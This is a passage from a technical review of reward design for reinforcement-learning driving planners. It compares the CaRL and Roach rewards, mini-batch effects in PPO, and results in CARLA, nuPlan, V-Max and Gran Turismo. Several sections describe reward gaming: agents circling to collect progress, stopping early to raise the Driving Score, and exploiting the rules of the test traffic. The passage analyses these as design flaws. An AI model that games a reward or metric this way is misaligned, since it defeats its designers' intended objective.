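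A reward made only of penalties can make standing still the best policy. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that PPO converged to policies with near-zero speed when nothing in the reward favoured driving. Jaeger and colleagues mention an earlier system by Lu and colleagues whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, never moving would have been optimal if the surrounding traffic had reacted to the car. The system still learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because the cars around it were replayed and would hit a stationary vehicle.

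Multiplying reward terms also has drawbacks. When one factor is zero, the others have no effect, so if driving on the pavement sets a factor to zero, speeding there doesn't lower the reward further. Several moderate faults also shrink the reward quickly, which makes the remaining differences between good and bad actions harder to detect in noisy data. Some designs combine products and sums. *VILTA* (2026) multiplies four measures of driving style, so the car has to do well on all of them, and then adds a reward for following other vehicles and a safety penalty. The car can still trade driving style against these other two terms.

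### Leaving a beginner something to earn

An untrained policy chooses its steering and pedals almost at random, ten times a second, so it inevitably drives jerkily. If a jolt set the comfort factor to zero, it would wipe out the reward for the next 50 seconds, and another would probably follow before that time was up. The car would then earn nothing whatever it did, and PPO would have no better action to reinforce. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require the factor to stay above zero for any violation that an untrained policy cannot avoid. In CaRL, a car that exceeds all six comfort limits while also violating the time-to-collision limit still keeps 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its reward for progress.

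The lane and speeding factors can reach zero without causing the same harm. A car that has just started its route can earn a little reward before it drifts onto a lane marking or drives too fast. These penalties also end as soon as the car corrects itself, so the policy can learn from the difference between steps with and without reward.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, adopted a similar rule for a planner that learns from recorded drives. They multiply progress by six factors and keep five of them at 0.1 or above and comfort at 0.5 or above, so that poor driving reduces the reward without reversing the signal from progress. But the limits apply to each factor separately, so two factors at 0.1 leave only 1% of the reward. They also subtract penalties for near-critical violations, which can still make the reward of a step negative.

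In CaRL, only the penalty T can make standing still more rewarding than driving, so Jaeger and colleagues keep it small, at 1 point. On a one-kilometre route, 1 point corresponds to 10 metres of progress, so a policy early in training earns more by driving than by standing still if it covers more than 10 metres per collision. If the comfort and time-to-collision penalties have cut its reward to a quarter, it needs more than 40 metres. With T = 10, the two distances would be 100 and 400 metres, and a policy that could not yet drive that far would learn to stand still.

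The Roach car at the green light in the earlier calculation had to average about 15 seconds of driving per crash for setting off to be worthwhile. CaRL's car at 10 m/s needs one second, or four if its reward is cut to a quarter. It also gains nothing by running a red light to avoid a long wait, because entering on red ends the episode with a one-point penalty.

### A finite total and a shared optimum

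Jaeger and colleagues derive the design from three principles. The first is that the total reward is finite. If $C_t$ is the percentage of the route completed by step t, each step's progress is $C_{t+1} - C_t$, and the sum over an episode is the final percentage minus the initial one, which cannot exceed 100. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent keeps circling to collect the same progress reward. CaRL's car cannot do this because it can complete each stretch of the route only once, and it earns nothing at a red light.

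The second principle is that the reward should specify what to do but not how. For Jaeger and colleagues, this mainly means that no rule-based planner supplies a desired speed or position.

The third is that the best possible behaviour under the reward should also be the best under the benchmark's metric. This idea comes from *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023). Ordinary supervised training needs an objective with a usable gradient, so researchers often train on a substitute for the score they care about and get solutions that are suboptimal for that score. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the objective's gradient, so it can optimize something much closer to the score itself. In CARLA, a car that completes its route without breaking any condition earns 100 points of reward before discounting and a Driving Score of 100.

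That agreement holds only for a perfect drive. Each infraction scales down the whole Driving Score, so a poor driver can score higher by stopping early. Suppose a car would commit infractions at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its route, each with the median penalty factor of 0.65. Finishing gives 100 × 0.65⁵, or about 12. Stopping just before the third infraction gives 50 × 0.65², or about 21. When the CARLA Leaderboard organisers introduced a revised infraction score in version 2.1, they reported that participants had discovered this strategy, which they regard as contrary to the spirit of the competition.

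CaRL's reward offers no such advantage, because an infraction does not reduce the reward already collected, apart from the single point lost for a collision or running a red light. The reward and the metric therefore favour different behaviour in an imperfect driver, and the behaviour favoured by the reward is closer to what the organisers wanted.

The reward does worse on a check that Knox and colleagues propose, which compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any reasonable person would prefer the second. Without discounting, as in their comparison, CaRL's reward gives the first car 50 − 1 = 49 points and the second 0. Knox and colleagues could estimate the totals for nine published reward functions, and seven of them also put the two cars in the wrong order.

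Knox and colleagues discuss a practical reason to use a smaller collision penalty. A penalty large enough to satisfy the check could correctly train a beginner policy not to drive, since it is not yet fit to, and training would stall. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. Termination has part of this effect in CaRL, since a better driver loses more reward by crashing, but the competent driver in the example still loses only 11 points. That equals 110 metres of progress, which is far too little to reflect the harm of a collision on a public road and makes sense only as a training signal in a simulator.

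### Simple in how the terms combine

CaRL's reward has eleven conditions, two more than the Roach reward it replaces. Roach has four terms that apply at every step and five ways for the episode to end. CaRL's comfort condition alone contains six limits. Jaeger and colleagues describe CaRL's reward as "a single intuitive reward term", which is accurate for the source of reward but not for the number of things a designer has to define.

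The reward also partly constrains how the car drives. Knox and colleagues give lane centring as an example of a shaping term, since it is a rule of thumb for driving well and not an outcome anybody wants for itself. Jaeger and colleagues say they included it to give lane markings a meaning. Without it, the car still learns to drive but ignores lanes and uses the whole drivable surface. The time-to-collision factor likewise depends on a hand-written forecast, which will be wrong whenever somebody is about to brake or turn.

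The speeding factor comes close to setting a target speed. At 2 km/h above a limit of 30, a car covers 7% more ground per step but keeps only 75% of the reward for that distance, so exceeding the limit never increases the reward. Below the limit, discounting favours going faster, so the best speed on an empty road is the limit itself. CaRL omits the part of Roach's rule that calculates how much to slow down for each light, pedestrian or vehicle. The policy has to learn this from infractions, with much less guidance at each step.

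A car that drives the example route receives a thousand small rewards along the way, whereas GPUDrive by default gives a single reward on arrival, so the timing of the reward is not minimal either.

CaRL is simple mainly in how its terms combine. The designers still had to choose the factor of 0.5, the 500 steps, the 8 km/h margin and the comfort limits, and a poor choice could make the car too cautious or careless. But none of these numbers can make the reward for progress negative. Only T can make driving earn less than standing still, and only if the car crashes or runs a red light before earning a single point.

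## What larger mini-batches did to each reward, and the possible reasons

CaRL's reward gives a car less step-by-step guidance than Roach's. Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO policies with both rewards. With mini-batches of 256 samples, a size common in earlier work, CaRL's reward produced worse driving than Roach's, but with mini-batches of 1,024 it produced better driving. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Driving Score (DS) on longest6 v2 over five training runs with different random seeds. Each run used 10 million samples, and each finished policy drove the benchmark three times.

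| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each mean comes from five runs, so its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5. The 32-point drop for Roach's reward is almost ten times the standard error of that difference, and the 17-point rise for CaRL's is a little over three times. Chance is unlikely to explain either change. The gap between the two best settings, 38 against 34, is 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two rewards respond differently to mini-batch size, but it does little to show that CaRL's reward trains a better driver on 10 million samples when each reward is used with its better mini-batch size.

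In this comparison, Jaeger and colleagues trained both rewards with the standard PPO settings for Atari video games instead of Roach's original settings. The learning rate is 25 times higher, and each batch yields 16 updates instead of 960. With Roach's reward, this change and a small one in how the finished policy picks its actions raised the DS from 22 to 34, and training time fell from 32 hours to 22. The composite reward therefore had good settings at a mini-batch size of 256, but Jaeger and colleagues report no search for settings that might suit it at 1,024.

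To enlarge the mini-batch, Jaeger and colleagues ran each simulator for four times as many steps between rounds of updates. In the Atari settings, eight simulators contribute 128 steps each, for a batch of 1,024. With 512 steps each, the batch grows to 4,096. PPO still splits it into four mini-batches and passes over it four times. The change therefore simultaneously quadrupled the samples averaged in each update, quadrupled the data the policy collected before it changed, and cut the number of updates in the whole run to a quarter.

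### The policy that stayed parked

With a mini-batch size of 1,024, the policy trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues describe standing still as a local optimum, because a stationary car gets good position and heading rewards and loses reward only for its speed.

Roach's formula shows why a beginner might keep standing still. A car standing in the middle of a clear lane earns 0 per step, leaving aside the small steering penalty. If it sets off at 3 m/s and drifts until it is one metre off centre and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) out of line with the lane, it earns 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2. At 6 m/s the same errors would leave it with +0.3, but if the car cannot steer, its errors will soon grow, and the episode ends with a further penalty when it is 3.5 metres from the centre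 line. To earn more by driving than by standing still, the car has to learn both to accelerate and to steer. It cannot practise steering while parked, because turning the wheels of a stationary car changes neither its position nor its heading.

Under CaRL's reward, the same clumsy start earns about 0.013 points per step on a one-kilometre route with 3.5-metre-wide lanes, while standing still earns nothing. So the car can learn to accelerate first and steer afterwards.

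Results with another additive reward partly support this account. In preliminary CARLA experiments, Jaeger and colleagues tried a reward that added speed compliance, comfort and time to collision to progress, and driving got worse. They attribute this to the same local optimum, since a stationary car scores perfectly on everything except progress. The reward trained well in nuPlan, where the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and cannot avoid driving. According to the listed settings, that run used mini-batches of 8,192. Large mini-batches therefore do not ruin additive rewards in general, and the failure in CARLA probably depends on the car starting at rest.

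But the parking problem cannot fully explain the effect of larger mini-batches, since Roach's reward is the same at both sizes. With 256 samples per update, PPO learned to drive despite this problem.

### Less noise in each update

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make the optimisation smoother and therefore more prone to local optima. This is one hypothesis, which they did not test separately.

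The random error in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so increasing the mini-batch from 256 to 1,024 samples halves the random error of each update. Near a local optimum, the true gradient points back towards the optimum, so only the random error can move the policy away from it.

Halving the random error in each update could make a nearly parked policy much less likely to move towards driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each update moves the policy 1 unit towards standing still on average, with a random error of 2 units. Ten updates then move it 10 units on average, with an error of 2 × √10, or about 6.3. The chance that they move it towards driving instead is about 6%. With an error of 1 unit per update, that chance falls below 0.1%.

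Measurements from language-model training suggest that the noise shrinks roughly in line with the formula. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) varied the batch size in PPO training. Between 256 and 2,048, the size of the policy's gradient fell in proportion to the batch size raised to the power −0.471, close to the −0.5 expected if noise dominates. At that rate, quadrupling the batch would cut the gradient to 52% of its size. The critic's gradient hardly shrank and stayed noisier. In the CARLA experiment, the noise probably shrank less than this, because the extra samples came from running the same eight simulators for longer.

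It is less clear whether noise helps a policy find better behaviour. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that value-based agents often did better with batches below the standard size, and that batch size seemed to affect how they explored. This fits the hypothesis, although PPO is not value-based.

In the closest evidence on PPO, however, noise kept the policy from improving and did not help it escape a local optimum. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained a policy to move 512 differently shaped simulated robots. In runs that got stuck at a mediocre level, the policy still changed a great deal from one round to the next, bouncing around a local optimum because each round took too large a step on too little data. When they restarted a stuck policy with a stronger pull towards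 its earlier versions, it began to improve again at once. Larger batches also made such stagnation less likely.

Roach's DS had earlier collapsed to 2 at a mini-batch size of 256, after a 25-fold increase in its learning rate. That run had plenty of noise, so a DS of 2 doesn't by itself indicate too little noise.

Beukman and colleagues restrict their conclusions to tasks with dense rewards, where a small change in behaviour produces a small change in return, and leave tasks that require strong exploration to future work. Roach's reward is dense, but getting a policy that keeps the car parked to start driving is partly an exploration problem. Beukman and colleagues' results therefore weaken the noise hypothesis for CARLA but do not refute it.

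### A quarter as many updates

The larger mini-batch also left PPO with fewer chances to change the policy. From the settings that Jaeger and colleagues report, the counts for 10 million samples are

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{1{,}024} \times 16 \approx 156{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \times 16 \approx 39{,}000$$

for mini-batches of 256 and 1,024. The initial learning rate in the listed settings is 0.00025 at both ends of the scale, for the Atari baseline and for the much larger final run, and the paper mentions no adjustment in between. It reports no run in which the number of updates was the same, or in which a higher learning rate made up for the lost ones.

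Adam, the usual optimiser for PPO, changes each weight by about the learning rate at every update, so adding up the learning rates of all updates gives a rough idea of how far the network's weights could move in total. In the Atari settings, the rate falls linearly to zero over the run, so its average is half the initial value. The failed run at 1,024 has the lowest sum, about 4.9, compared with about 19.5 for the run at 256 and up to 7.8 for Roach's original settings, which make some 781,000 much smaller updates.

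The description of the failed policy fits this explanation rather well. The car has begun to accelerate but cannot yet steer, so the policy seems to be leaving the local optimum very late. By then the schedule has reduced the learning rate to a small fraction of its starting value, so the policy can change little before the run ends. A policy truly trapped at standing still should not have begun to accelerate at all.

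Beukman and colleagues found that larger mini-batches can hurt PPO even when the reward stays the same. They compared three ways to use the additional data from more parallel simulators: more mini-batches of the same size, larger mini-batches with the same learning rate, and larger mini-batches with a learning rate that grows with the square root of their size. Adding mini-batches worked most reliably, and enlarging them at a fixed learning rate hurt performance. They then reduced the mini-batch size in a published set of robot-hand tasks from 98,304 back to 16,384, which gave six times as many updates per pass. This improved the results significantly, but it also made each update noisier, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

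Fewer updates are not always harmful. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training language models to reason, found that batches of 1,024 to 8,192 sequences gave very similar results for the same amount of data, even though the largest batches meant far fewer updates at the same learning rate. This held only when each batch was used for a single update and was not too small. However, that model was already strong when reinforcement learning began, whereas the car starts out unable to drive, and early training may be more sensitive to the number of updates. *EasyPPO* (2026), also working with a language model, varied how many mini-batches the critic receives from each batch. With more, smaller mini-batches, the critic became useful sooner, while fewer, larger ones gave better predictions later.

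CaRL's own results are the main difficulty for the update-count explanation. With the simple reward, DS rose by 17 points after the same cut from 156,000 updates to 39,000. When Jaeger and colleagues then reduced the passes over each batch from four to three, which leaves about 29,000 updates, DS was 40 ± 2, no worse than before. So 39,000 updates are enough for PPO to learn to drive in CARLA, at least with that reward. Too few updates can explain the collapse only if Roach's reward needs more of them. It might need more because of the parking problem. If the policy has to get through a long stretch in which early attempts to drive do not increase its reward, training may end before it does.

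Both explanations therefore imply that standing still is attractive under Roach's reward. They differ on whether the car would have learned to drive if training at 1,024 had continued. It would have if the problem was too few updates, but it would have stayed parked if the problem was too little noise.

### Why the simple reward improved

A reduction in noise is the obvious candidate to explain the gain of 17 points. CaRL's car learns about danger mainly from infractions, which are rare but have large consequences. A half-trained car might crash once a minute. A batch of 1,024 samples covers 102 seconds of driving, spread over eight simulators, so it would contain 1.7 crashes on average. If the crashes occur independently, about 18% of such batches contain none. In those rounds the policy is rewarded for progress, and only the critic's predictions reflect the risk of crashing. A batch of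 4,096 samples covers 410 seconds and contains about seven crashes on average, and only about one such batch in a thousand has none.

Roach's reward depends less on such events because its speed term responds to every obstacle the detector finds, so averaging over more samples helps it less. The standard deviation between training runs with CaRL's reward fell from 11 to 3, which fits this explanation. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of larger mini-batches from that of collecting more data between rounds, because both grew fourfold.

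### Rule-based targets and exploration hints

The limits of Roach's rule-based targets cannot explain the collapse, because a policy trained with the same rules scored 34 points at the smaller mini-batch size. They could explain part of the 4-point gap between the best settings, if that gap is real. Roach's reward favours speeds of at most 22 km/h, while other traffic on longest6 v2 drives at up to 80 km/h. However, PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scores 73 on the same benchmark at an average of 12.5 km/h. The comparison is imperfect because PDM-Lite has privileged knowledge of coming hazards, but it suggests that slow driving alone does not limit a policy to 34 points.

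The exploration hints have attracted less attention. They were an extra term in Roach's original training, separate from the reward. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term and describes it in detail. When an episode ends, the term nudges the policy's action distribution over the last 100 steps towards braking if the car collided, or towards the throttle if it was blocked. It was thus a direct remedy for cars that don't move.

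According to Jaeger and colleagues' list, the Atari settings do not include these hints. Roach's reward did well without them at a mini-batch size of 256, but at 1,024 the policy failed in exactly the situation the throttle hint addresses. Jaeger and colleagues do not report whether turning that hint back on would have helped. Someone who wanted to keep the composite reward at large mini-batch sizes would probably try that first.

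### Would another algorithm behave the same way?

Jaeger and colleagues chose PPO because it sums up observed rewards. For the same reason, they suspect that value-based algorithms would have more difficulty with CaRL's reward, but they have not tested this.

The contrast is one of degree. PPO blends observed rewards with the critic's predictions, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix. At λ = 1 it uses the critic only as a point of comparison, and at 0 it looks one step ahead and takes everything else from the critic. CaRL uses λ = 0.95. An observed reward k steps ahead then has a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)ᵏ, and these weights add up to

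$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 17$$

compared with 100 for the full discounted return. The critic's predictions account for the rest. With ten steps a second, the policy learns directly from about two seconds of observed rewards. That is long enough to connect late braking with a crash, but the reward that lies beyond a red light reaches the policy mostly through the critic.

An algorithm's reliance on such predictions also affects how much it gains from larger batches. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that has no critic, on simulated control tasks. PPO led in almost every setting at the smallest batch sizes, but GRPO matched or beat it in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest. GRPO overtook PPO most consistently when PPO relied heavily on its critic. The paper attributes this to systematic errors in the critic's predictions, which reduce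 noise but can be biased, whereas larger batches remove only the noise.

For driving, this suggests that CaRL's reward may work well with large batches partly because PPO uses observed returns. A value-based algorithm might gain less from larger batches. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* is consistent with this, since the effect of batch size there depended critically on how many steps of observed reward went into each prediction. However, none of this work used a driving reward, and Roach's reward might also respond differently with another algorithm.

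### Runs that would separate the explanations

Three more runs with Roach's reward would help a lot in distinguishing the two possible causes. The expected results assume that only one of them is at work.

| Run | Updates | If too little noise is the cause | If too few updates are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch of 1,024, 40 million samples | 156,000 | Car stays parked | Car learns to drive |
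| Mini-batch of 256, 10 million samples, one pass over each batch instead of four | 39,000 | Car learns to drive | Car stays parked |
| Mini-batch of 1,024, 10 million samples, with random error added to match 256 | 39,000 | Car learns to drive | Car stays parked |

Raising the learning rate at a mini-batch size of 1,024 would be useful in practice, but if the car then learned to drive, either explanation could still be right. Doubling the rate would let the policy change more, and it would also double the random part of each update, which the larger mini-batch had halved.

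Another check would need no new training because it uses the existing runs with mini-batches of 256. After 2.5 million samples, those runs had made 39,000 updates, the same number as the failed runs, though at a higher average learning rate. If policies saved at that point could already drive, a shortage of updates would be a less convincing explanation for the failures.

One could also test the parking problem by starting the CARLA car at a moderate speed, as nuPlan does, or by restoring the throttle hint. A third option is to copy the outputs of Lim and colleagues' planner, which uses Roach's reward. Its policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route, and a conventional controller steers. With this setup, an untrained policy that accelerates would stay roughly in its lane and earn more than a parked car. If Roach's reward then worked at large mini-batches, the likely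 cause of the parking would be the need to learn steering and acceleration together.

The experiment also doesn't show which property of the reward matters, because Roach's and CaRL's rewards differ in several ways at once. They differ in how their terms combine, in whether rules supply a target speed, and in how far the car may stray before the episode ends (3.5 metres for Roach, 30 for CaRL). Further tests could change one property at a time, for example by multiplying Roach's terms instead of adding them, or by keeping the sum and relaxing the 3.5-metre limit.

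The comparison also covers only two mini-batch sizes, so it doesn't show whether the drop from 34 to 2 is gradual or sudden. Outside evidence supports only the result for the simple reward. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of CaRL's form with PPO and mini-batches of 4,096 to improve a camera-based policy, raising its DS on longest6 v2 from 18 to 40. That policy had already learned to drive by imitation, so it never had to discover that moving is rewarded. Roach's is the only composite reward that Jaeger and colleagues tested at both sizes. Think2Drive's might do better, since it gives a point for every metre travelled and lets the car stray 15 metres from the route.

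## Training on hundreds of millions of samples, and cases where added terms helped

CaRL's reward still worked with large mini-batches, so Jaeger and colleagues could speed up training by running many simulators in parallel. They went from 8 copies of CARLA to 128, from 10 million samples to 300 million, and from mini-batches of 1,024 to 16,384. The Driving Score (DS) on longest6 v2 rose from 31 ± 7, averaged over five training runs, to 64 ± 2, averaged over only three.

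### Comparison with other planners in CARLA

| Planner | Method | DS | Route completion | Pedestrian collision rate | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
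| Think2Drive, as rebuilt | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

CaRL and PlanT have almost the same DS for different reasons. PlanT, which learned from about 470,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving, finishes nearly every route but has more collisions. CaRL often misses motorway exits, which lowers its route completion. It is also often too slow to escape a car that runs a red light and hits it from behind, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault.

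PDM-Lite reads the type and parameters of each upcoming hazard from the simulator, which no real car could do, and it applies special rules for some hazard types. Its score of 73 is therefore a poor basis for judging planners that have to infer upcoming hazards from the scene.

The score of 7 for Think2Drive is weak evidence about its reward, since Jaeger and colleagues had to guess several settings. Think2Drive's developers had reported a DS of 56.8 on "official" test routes that they did not specify. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these were CARLA's unmodified long routes, which contain about 90 hazards each. Think2Drive's published success rate is 84% per hazard. If each failure multiplies the score by the median penalty of 0.65 and nothing else goes wrong, the expected DS is

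$$100 \times (0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.65)^{90} \approx 0.6$$

### What the lead over Roach consists of

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach comes from many changes that Jaeger and colleagues made one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | DS |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 22 |
| Atari settings for PPO | 34 |
| CaRL's reward with mini-batches of 1,024 | 38 |
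| Three passes over each batch instead of four | 40 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | 42 |
| Extra inputs for the critic and a restricted action distribution | 41 |
| Wider view, with the route visible only inside intersections | 31 |
| 300 million samples with mini-batches of 16,384 | 64 |

The steps of one or two points are within the variation between training runs. The drop from 41 to 31 is larger and came from a deliberate change to the input. Roach's overhead image covers 30 metres ahead of the car but only 8 metres behind it. If the car drives at 16 km/h and another approaches from behind at 80 km/h, 8 metres gives it less than half a second of warning. CaRL's image extends 50 metres to the rear, which gives 2.8 seconds, and 78 metres to the front. With this view and the freedom to choose its own lane, the car had about a third fewer collisions with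 vehicles, but it took more wrong turns, and route completion fell from 94% to 63%.

More training recovered much of that loss, so part of the 33-point gain from scale makes up for a harder input. The gain is 22 points over the best small run, which had Roach's narrower view. Jaeger and colleagues consider the wider view important for any score above 50, so the benefits of more training and a wider view probably depended on each other.

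Most of the extra data went into averaging. From the listed settings, the small run made about 29,000 updates and the large one

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000}{65{,}536} \times 12 \approx 55{,}000$$

The policy thus saw 30 times as much driving but received less than twice as many updates, each averaged over 16 times as many samples. This fits the earlier finding that CaRL's reward benefits from larger mini-batches. However, mini-batch size and the variety of situations grew together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

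Jaeger and colleagues never trained a policy with Roach's reward on 300 million samples. They had good reason not to try it with mini-batches of 16,384, because it had already failed at 1,024. But it worked at 256, and a 300-million-sample run at that size would take about 24 days on one GPU at the speed of their training code. Without such a run, nobody knows whether Roach's reward would have stayed near 34 or come close to 64 with the same data and the same view. The experiments show that CaRL's reward made a one-week run possible, but not how much worse a composite reward would do with slower training.

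### The survival bonus in nuPlan

A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After that point the car can earn no more progress, so an infraction costs it almost nothing. Jaeger and colleagues found that PPO then learned to drive aggressively for quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step that the car stays in the scene:

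$$r_t^* = (1 - s)\, r_t + \frac{100\, s}{N}$$

N is the number of steps in a scene, 150, and s is the share of the reward that goes to survival. With the chosen value of s = 0.6, the car receives 0.4 points for each step it survives. A full scene gives up to 60 points for survival and 40 for progress. A car that completes its route after ten seconds can still receive 20 points, before discounting, over the remaining 50 steps, but if it crashes it loses whatever it has not yet received.

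The bonus is an additive term of the kind the rest of the design avoids. With it, a car that never moves collects 60 of the 100 points. The bonus did no visible harm in nuPlan, where CaRL trained on 500 million samples, with replayed traffic in half the scenes and reactive traffic in the other half. The table compares CaRL's closed-loop scores (CLS) with those of other planners on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes.

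| Planner | Method | CLS, replayed traffic | CLS, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL with an additive reward | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |

Diffusion Planner loses 7 points when the traffic reacts, because it learned from recordings alone. CaRL loses less than 1, but it trained with the same car-following rule that controls the reactive test traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, warn that a policy can learn to exploit the regularities of that rule. They also note that Val14 requires little interaction. PDM-Closed scores above 92 by only following its lane at one of several speeds and checking for collisions.

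### Adding the terms back

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against a general preference for CaRL's original reward. Jaeger and colleagues stopped multiplying progress by the factors for time to collision, speeding and comfort. Instead they added these three terms to progress in the ratio that the CLS itself uses. Leaving aside the scale and the terminal infractions, the reward becomes

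$$\frac{5 \cdot \text{progress} + 5 \cdot \text{time to collision} + 4 \cdot \text{speed compliance} + 2 \cdot \text{comfort}}{16}$$

CLS rose by about 2.5 points in both kinds of traffic. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both. The run also used a billion samples instead of 500 million and mini-batches of 8,192 instead of 4,096, so the reward may not be the only cause of the improvement.

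In replayed traffic, the new policy drove more smoothly and made more progress, but it did not cause fewer collisions. Its comfort score rose from 89.1 to 97.1, which added about 1 point to CLS at a weight of 2/16. Progress and time to collision together added about another point. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions hardly changed (97.4 before and 97.2 after).

Comfort may have improved because it counted for more. In the original nuPlan reward, breaking one comfort limit removes a twelfth of the progress reward for the rest of the scene. Progress is worth at most 40 points, so the loss is at most 3.3 points out of 100. In the CLS, comfort is worth 12.5 out of 100. A heavier comfort factor in the multiplicative reward might have had a similar effect, but Jaeger and colleagues did not test one. They attribute the gain to the match between reward and metric, since the CLS contains the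 same weighted sum.

The sum also rewards a car for standing still. A stationary car loses only the part for progress, so it scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 out of 16, or 69%. A policy early in training that makes full progress but fails on time to collision also gets 11, and if it drives jerkily as well, it gets 9. The CLS itself does not have this flaw because it includes a pass-or-fail check for progress, which gives a parked car a score of zero.

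Jaeger and colleagues attribute the additive reward's poor results in CARLA to this, since the car there starts at rest, whereas in nuPlan it starts at the human driver's speed. Stopping from 10 m/s takes about three seconds of full braking under the limits they set on the policy's commands. An untrained policy that starts at that speed, and whose commands average out to the middle of the range, would slow by 0.4 m/s per second and still be moving at 4 m/s when the scene ends, unless it left the road or hit something first. It therefore receives the reward for progress from the first step, while a policy in CARLA has to discover that reward by starting to move.

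Jaeger and colleagues' second reason is that replayed cars do not brake for a stationary car and may hit it. This is less convincing, because half of the training scenes for the original nuPlan policy had reactive traffic, and its reward ignored collisions while the car was stationary. If the additive version kept these rules, replayed traffic could still make parking less attractive, because the one-second forecast would show the approaching car overlapping the parked one, and the parked car would lose its 5 parts for time to collision.

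### Comfort and speed terms in V-Max

Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, compared three rewards in Waymax under otherwise identical conditions. Each reward contains the previous one:

- The safety reward is −1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light, all of which end the episode.
- The navigation reward adds 0.2 for every step in which the car advances and subtracts 0.6 while it is off its route.
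- The behaviour reward adds 0.5 for every comfortable step and up to 0.3 for driving near the speed limit, and subtracts 0.6 for exceeding it.

The table shows the mean over three training runs. Progress is a percentage of the distance the human driver covered, and it can exceed 100 because the car may keep driving where the human stopped. The V-Max score is a variant of nuPlan's CLS on a scale from 0 to 1.

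| Reward | Scenes without a failure (%) | Progress | Comfort | V-Max score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7 | 79 | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 97.3 | 165 | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 96.2 | 200 | 35 | 0.83 |

Adding a goal to the penalties greatly improved the result, but then adding terms for driving style made it slightly worse. Comfort fell from 50 to 35 even though the third reward included a term for it at every step. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the incentive to drive fast outweighed a comfort signal that was hard to learn. This is difficult to check because their published formula gives the speed term as 0.3 × max(v/v_limit, 1), which is constant below the speed limit and so would not encourage a slow car to speed up. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would fit their description. In that case, a car driving uncomfortably at the speed limit receives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 per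 step, the same as a comfortable parked car.

The comparison used 25 million steps and mini-batches of 64, which is small compared with CaRL's training, so it cannot show how performance under each of the three rewards changes with scale. Charraut and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the value-based algorithms that Jaeger and colleagues suspected might struggle with simple rewards, yet it learned well from a reward based on progress and infractions. Its best run scored 0.88, against 0.78 for PPO, although Charraut and colleagues had spent most of their tuning effort on SAC. Their scenes last only nine seconds, so the result may not extend to kilometre-long routes with red lights.

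### Gran Turismo Sophy

An older success with a many-term reward comes from racing. An early policy for the game Gran Turismo Sport learned from a reward for progress along the course and beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players, but it drove with no other cars on the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) then introduced Gran Turismo Sophy, which had to race against opponents.

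DeepLearning.AI's summary, *fast and daring wins the race*, lists the terms of Sophy's reward. Sophy earned points for distance travelled and for gaining ground on opponents. It lost points for skidding, touching a wall, leaving the course, colliding with an opponent or letting one gain ground. It was also penalized in typical situations where a driver is at fault. In time trials, Sophy lapped faster than three of the world's top players of the game.

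A car has little incentive to park under this reward, because a stationary car loses ground to every opponent that is still moving. The additive reward in nuPlan also worked where the car could not easily learn to stand still. Both cases fit the view that sums of terms cause trouble mainly when they reward a policy for doing nothing early in training. The terms for gaining and losing ground also resemble the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. If they have equal weights, a car that overtakes and then falls back gains almost nothing. Sophy's success does not show which of the other terms it needed.

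### Reward ablations from 2025 and 2026

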